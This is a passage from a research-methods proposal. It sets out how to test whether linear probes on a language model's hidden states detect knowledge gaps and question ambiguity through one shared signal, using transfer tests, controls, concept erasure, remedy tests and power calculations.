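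The cell that combines ambiguity with a knowledge gap needs a stricter definition. A model that can't name either voice actor may have learned about both films or only one. Tang and colleagues would assign an ambiguity of zero in both cases, and they acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings that a model recognises but can't answer. The experimenters should ask the model separately which Disney versions exist and keep the question in this cell only if the model names both films.

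### Deciding what the model knows

The labels come from repeated sampling. The thresholds are proposals:

1. Ask the model each clear version twenty times, with an instruction to answer directly.
2. Have a second language model compare each answer with the correct one, and check a sample of its verdicts by hand.
3. Count the fact as known if at least 18 answers are right.
4. Count it as unknown if at most two are right and no single wrong answer appears more than ten times.
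5. Keep an ambiguous question only if the model knows the answers to both readings or to neither.

A fact the model gets right half the time has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of counting as known. The model is instructed to answer directly because Srey and colleagues found that asking for a one-sentence explanation generally made probes worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

The limit on repeated wrong answers keeps false beliefs out of the unknown group. A model that wrongly names Sebastian Cabot, the voice of the panther, twenty times out of twenty isn't guessing. Tang and colleagues point out that their method can't reliably distinguish such an error from knowledge. Checking the answers against a key identifies these errors, and the questions that produce them should form a separate group. It would be useful to test whether a knowledge-gap probe flags them, since users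 are likely to believe a confident error.

Ambiguous questions need a similar check, because models often settle on one reading. The models in *Why Don't You Know?* almost never asked for clarification. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models often recognise an ambiguous question when asked directly but still answer it in ordinary use. The experimenters should therefore report results separately for ambiguous questions that split the model's answers between readings and for those that always produce the same answer. If a probe for knowledge gaps responds to the first group but not the second, the likely reason is that the model wasn't uncertain about the second.

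### Training on one kind and testing on the other

The *knowledge probe* learns to tell known facts from unknown ones, using only clear questions. The *ambiguity probe* learns to tell clear questions from ambiguous ones, using only known facts. Both read the last token of the prompt at the same layer, which the experimenters choose using a separate set of questions. The probes are linear because Srey and colleagues found that more complex probes generally did worse on new datasets.

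Each probe then faces both comparisons, on questions about films that weren't in its training data. These AUROC scores are invented to show what three outcomes might look like:

| Invented outcome | Knowledge probe, known vs unknown | Ambiguity probe, known vs unknown | Ambiguity probe, clear vs ambiguous | Knowledge probe, clear vs ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared signal | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
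| Two separate signals | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Partial overlap | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

Start with the scores of 0.80 and 0.82, which show how well each probe does the task it was trained for. If these are near 0.5, a failure to transfer means nothing. Otherwise, compare the two probes on the same task by calculating how much of the advantage over guessing survives:

$$\text{share retained} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{transferred}} - 0.5}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{trained for the task}} - 0.5}$$

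With partial overlap, the ambiguity probe retains 0.10 of 0.30 on unknown facts, or 33 percent. With one shared signal, it retains 87 percent.

Transfer can work in one direction and mostly fail in the other, even if there is a shared signal. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers with independent noise. A knowledge gap raises the first by one standard deviation. An ambiguous question does the same, but it also raises the second number by three standard deviations, perhaps because of its vague wording. The best linear probes would score as follows:

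| Probe | Known vs unknown | Clear vs ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge probe | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Ambiguity probe | 0.59 | 0.99 |

The ambiguity probe relies mostly on the second number because it predicts ambiguity better, but that number contains no information about knowledge gaps. Hager and colleagues tested only transfer from ambiguity to knowledge gaps. A failure in that direction counts against using a detector trained on ambiguity to find knowledge gaps, but it can't rule out a shared signal that the knowledge probe would find.

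The fourth cell allows a further test. If the ambiguity probe can separate clear from ambiguous questions about known facts but not about unknown ones, the ambiguity signal may depend on knowing the competing answers.

The same probes can score questions that nobody can answer, such as "Who will voice the snake in the next film of The Jungle Book?" These can't have a known and an unknown version, because there is no fact to know. A probe could also distinguish them by their future tense, so the comparison group needs future-tense questions with known answers, such as "In which month will Christmas fall in 2046?"

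### Controls

The knowledge probe also serves as a correctness probe trained on the same dataset as the ambiguity probe, which the 2026 experiment lacked. If the experimenters then test both probes on exam questions such as GPQA and only the ambiguity probe fails, question format can't fully explain the failure.

A text-only classifier, such as the word-counting one that Kamiński and colleagues used, measures how well wording alone distinguishes the two kinds of question. Ahdritz and colleagues instead trained a baseline probe on the vector that the model assigns to a token before any layer has processed it. Averaging these vectors over the whole question would capture the model's vocabulary without its later processing. If a hidden-state probe does no better than either baseline, its accuracy is not evidence about uncertainty.

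Rewording the questions is another way to test for the same problem. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of ambiguous language with variations such as synonyms and changes in word order. Their linear probes sometimes identified ambiguity with more than 90 percent accuracy. Replacing "film" with "movie" in the Jungle Book question keeps it ambiguous, so the ambiguity probe's score should barely change.

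Fame is harder to control for, because models know more about famous films. The experiment could use two models and include only questions that exactly one of them can answer. A probe that measures only how obscure a film is would give each question much the same score in both models, so it couldn't be correct for both.

The probes could also transfer because they track the spread of the model's output, since answers split between Holloway and Johansson resemble a guess between two names. To test this, the experimenters should also rank the questions by the entropy of the model's first answer token. If the probes transfer no better than this score, they support only the weakest sense of "same signal", which is that the output spread is the same.

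*Shuffled labels* show what a meaningless probe would score. The experimenters randomly reassign the training labels, train a probe, test it on the other comparison and repeat this a few hundred times. The average should be close to 0.5, but individual scores can be far from it. Suppose the averages of clear and ambiguous questions lie three standard deviations apart, and hidden states vary equally along 50 directions. A random direction typically captures

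$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{50}} \approx 0.42$$

standard deviations of that difference, which gives an AUROC of about 0.62 or 0.38. A transfer score of 0.60 would then be unremarkable, however many questions the test contained. The same effect could explain some of the below-chance scores in published transfer tests.

Cosine similarity needs its own baseline, because small training sets push it towards zero. The experimenters can split each training set in half and train a probe on each half. Let $c_{KK}$ be the cosine between the two knowledge probes, $c_{AA}$ the cosine between the two ambiguity probes, and $c_{KA}$ the average cosine between a knowledge probe and an ambiguity probe. If the noise in the probes is independent, the cosine between the underlying directions is roughly

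$$\frac{c_{KA}}{\sqrt{c_{KK}\,c_{AA}}}$$

With the invented values $c_{KK} = 0.25$, $c_{AA} = 0.36$ and $c_{KA} = 0.15$, the corrected cosine is 0.5, although the raw cosine of 0.15 suggests that the directions are almost perpendicular. The knowledge and ambiguity probes must be trained on different clear questions about known facts, because sharing these questions would give the probes some noise in common and push $c_{KA}$ up.

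### Erasing one signal at a time

Erasure tests whether the information about one kind of uncertainty survives without the information about the other. For a yes/no label, the method by Belrose and colleagues that Slobodkin and colleagues applied to Flan-UL2 comes down to

$$h' = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the average hidden states of the two groups, $\mu$ is the overall average, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. The fraction is a linear probe's score for the question, scaled so that the two groups' average scores differ by 1. Subtracting this score times $\delta$ makes the two groups' average hidden states equal.

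The procedure has four steps:

1. Use the training questions to erase the difference between known and unknown facts.
2. Train a new knowledge probe on the erased hidden states. It should score about 0.5 on the test questions, or the erasure hasn't worked.
3. Train a new ambiguity probe on the same erased states and compare it with the original.
4. Repeat the procedure with the two signals swapped.

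Retraining the ambiguity probe on the erased states is important because a new probe can find any information about ambiguity that remains in them. Applying the old probe would mainly measure how much its direction overlaps with the erased one, which the cosine already shows.

If the model has one shared signal, erasing either difference should lower both probes to about 0.5. Erasing one of two separate signals should leave the other probe's score unchanged. But an unchanged score is only weak evidence that the signals are separate. In the example with two numbers, the entire knowledge signal is shared, yet erasing the knowledge difference lowers the ambiguity probe only from 0.99 to 0.98, because the second number is still there. Erasing the ambiguity difference lowers the knowledge probe only from 0.76 to 0.75. A drop to about 0.5 is stronger evidence of a shared signal, provided that the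 text controls have ruled out wording and fame.

Each hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a covariance matrix estimated from a few hundred questions has no inverse. The experimenters would need to estimate it from many thousands of other questions, which don't need labels, or compress the hidden states first. They should also erase something irrelevant, such as whether a question is about an actor or a director. If that lowers the scores just as much, the erasure is doing general damage to the hidden states.

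### Supplying the fact or clarifying the question

A probe that detects knowledge gaps should give a question a lower score once the prompt contains the missing fact, and a probe that detects ambiguity should give it a lower score once the user clarifies the question, for example by saying which film they mean. This *remedy test* works best on ambiguous questions about facts the model doesn't know, because both remedies apply to the same question.

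Before any sentence is added, both probes should give these questions high scores. The table shows what should happen next:

| Sentence added before the question | Separate signals: knowledge probe | Separate signals: ambiguity probe | One shared signal: both probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sterling Holloway voiced the snake in the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson in the 2016 film." | Falls | Stays high | Stay high or fall partway |
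| "My question is about the 1967 film." | Stays high | Falls | Stay high or fall partway |
| Both sentences | Falls | Falls | Fall |
| "Phil Harris voiced the bear in the 1967 film and Bill Murray in the 2016 film." | Stays high | Stays high | Stay high |

The sentence about the bear is a placebo because it has almost the same form as the sentence about the snake but doesn't answer the question. "My question is about the snake called Kaa" can serve as a placebo for the clarification, since the snake has that name in both films. The relevant measure is how much further a score falls with the remedy than with its placebo.

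The results of *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* show why placebos are necessary. Clarifying the questions in AmbigQA cut the entropy of Llama3-8B's answers by 37 percent when the diagnosis was ambiguity, but also by 24 percent when it was a knowledge gap, which a clarification shouldn't fix. So about two thirds of the effect wasn't specific to ambiguity.

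The extra words may have helped Llama recall the answer, as the researchers suggest. The way they selected questions could also explain part of the fall in disagreement. They kept only questions for which the first ten answers disagreed strongly, and some of that disagreement was due to chance. Ten new answers to each question would have disagreed less on average, even without a clarification.

In the same study, the researchers also supplied missing knowledge by finding a web passage about the concept the model seemed to lack. On physics questions from MMLU-Pro, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 30 to 72 percent and its entropy fell by 47 percent. Llama3-8B's accuracy rose only from 28 to 35 percent, and its entropy fell by 13 percent. Many of the remaining errors that the researchers inspected came from faulty logic or calculation. A remedy test on a small model should therefore use simple facts,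 supply them in one plain sentence and check that the model can then answer the clear version.

Su and Cardie tested models on ambiguous and clear questions, with and without Wikipedia passages. The models generally did better on the clear questions in both conditions. This is consistent with facts alone not resolving ambiguity, but the clear questions may also have been easier for other reasons.

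Added text can spoil the test, and a placebo only partly corrects this. Probes trained on questions alone may behave unpredictably when a sentence precedes the question, much as probes trained on single questions failed when Kamiński and colleagues spread a problem over several messages. The training questions should therefore also have neutral sentences in front of them.

A harder problem is that the model can copy a supplied fact without having learned it. If the knowledge probe actually detects unfamiliar film titles, its score may stay high even when the model uses the supplied fact to answer correctly, because the title is still unfamiliar. That would show the probe doesn't measure whether the model has an answer, but it wouldn't settle whether some other shared signal exists.

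### How many questions it would take

The smallest effect worth detecting determines the size of the test. Suppose that an AUROC of 0.55 is the lowest transfer score of interest, and the experimenters want an 80 percent chance of telling it from 0.50 at the usual 5 percent significance level. With $n$ questions in each group, the standard error near chance is about $1/\sqrt{6n}$ by Hanley and McNeil's formula. The required number is then

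$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{6\,(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)^2}$$

For 0.55, this gives about 520 questions per group. Smaller effects quickly become expensive:

| True AUROC | Questions needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 130 |
| 0.55 | 520 |
| 0.53 | 1,450 |
| 0.52 | 3,270 |

A test of this size can also show how large a missed effect could plausibly be. With 520 questions per group, an observed AUROC of 0.50 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.465 to 0.535. The experimenters could then reasonably conclude that the probe transfers too weakly to be useful, but not that the signals have nothing in common.

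Training needs fewer questions than testing. Srey and colleagues found that probes became useful with about 128 to 256 labelled examples and improved only modestly with more. The knowledge probe could learn from 260 known and 260 unknown facts, and the ambiguity probe from the clear and ambiguous versions of another 260 known facts. Adding the 520 known and 520 unknown facts for testing brings the total to about 1,800 usable questions. The experimenters would have to start with many more, because often only one of the two answers will count as known, or the model's results will fall between the thresholds.

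The 539 question sets from *Why Don't You Know?* wouldn't be enough. If a model knew half the facts, each group would have about 270 questions. That would be enough to detect an AUROC of about 0.57, but would leave no questions for training. Many of the paper's ambiguous questions may also be too vague to have two specific answers that a model could know.

A probe's direction can score above or below 0.5 on the transfer test by chance, and adding test questions doesn't reduce this effect. Training probes on shuffled labels measures how large it is. If those probes often score 0.60, the experimenters should repeat the experiment in other subjects and models to see whether the transfer scores consistently fall on the same side of 0.5.
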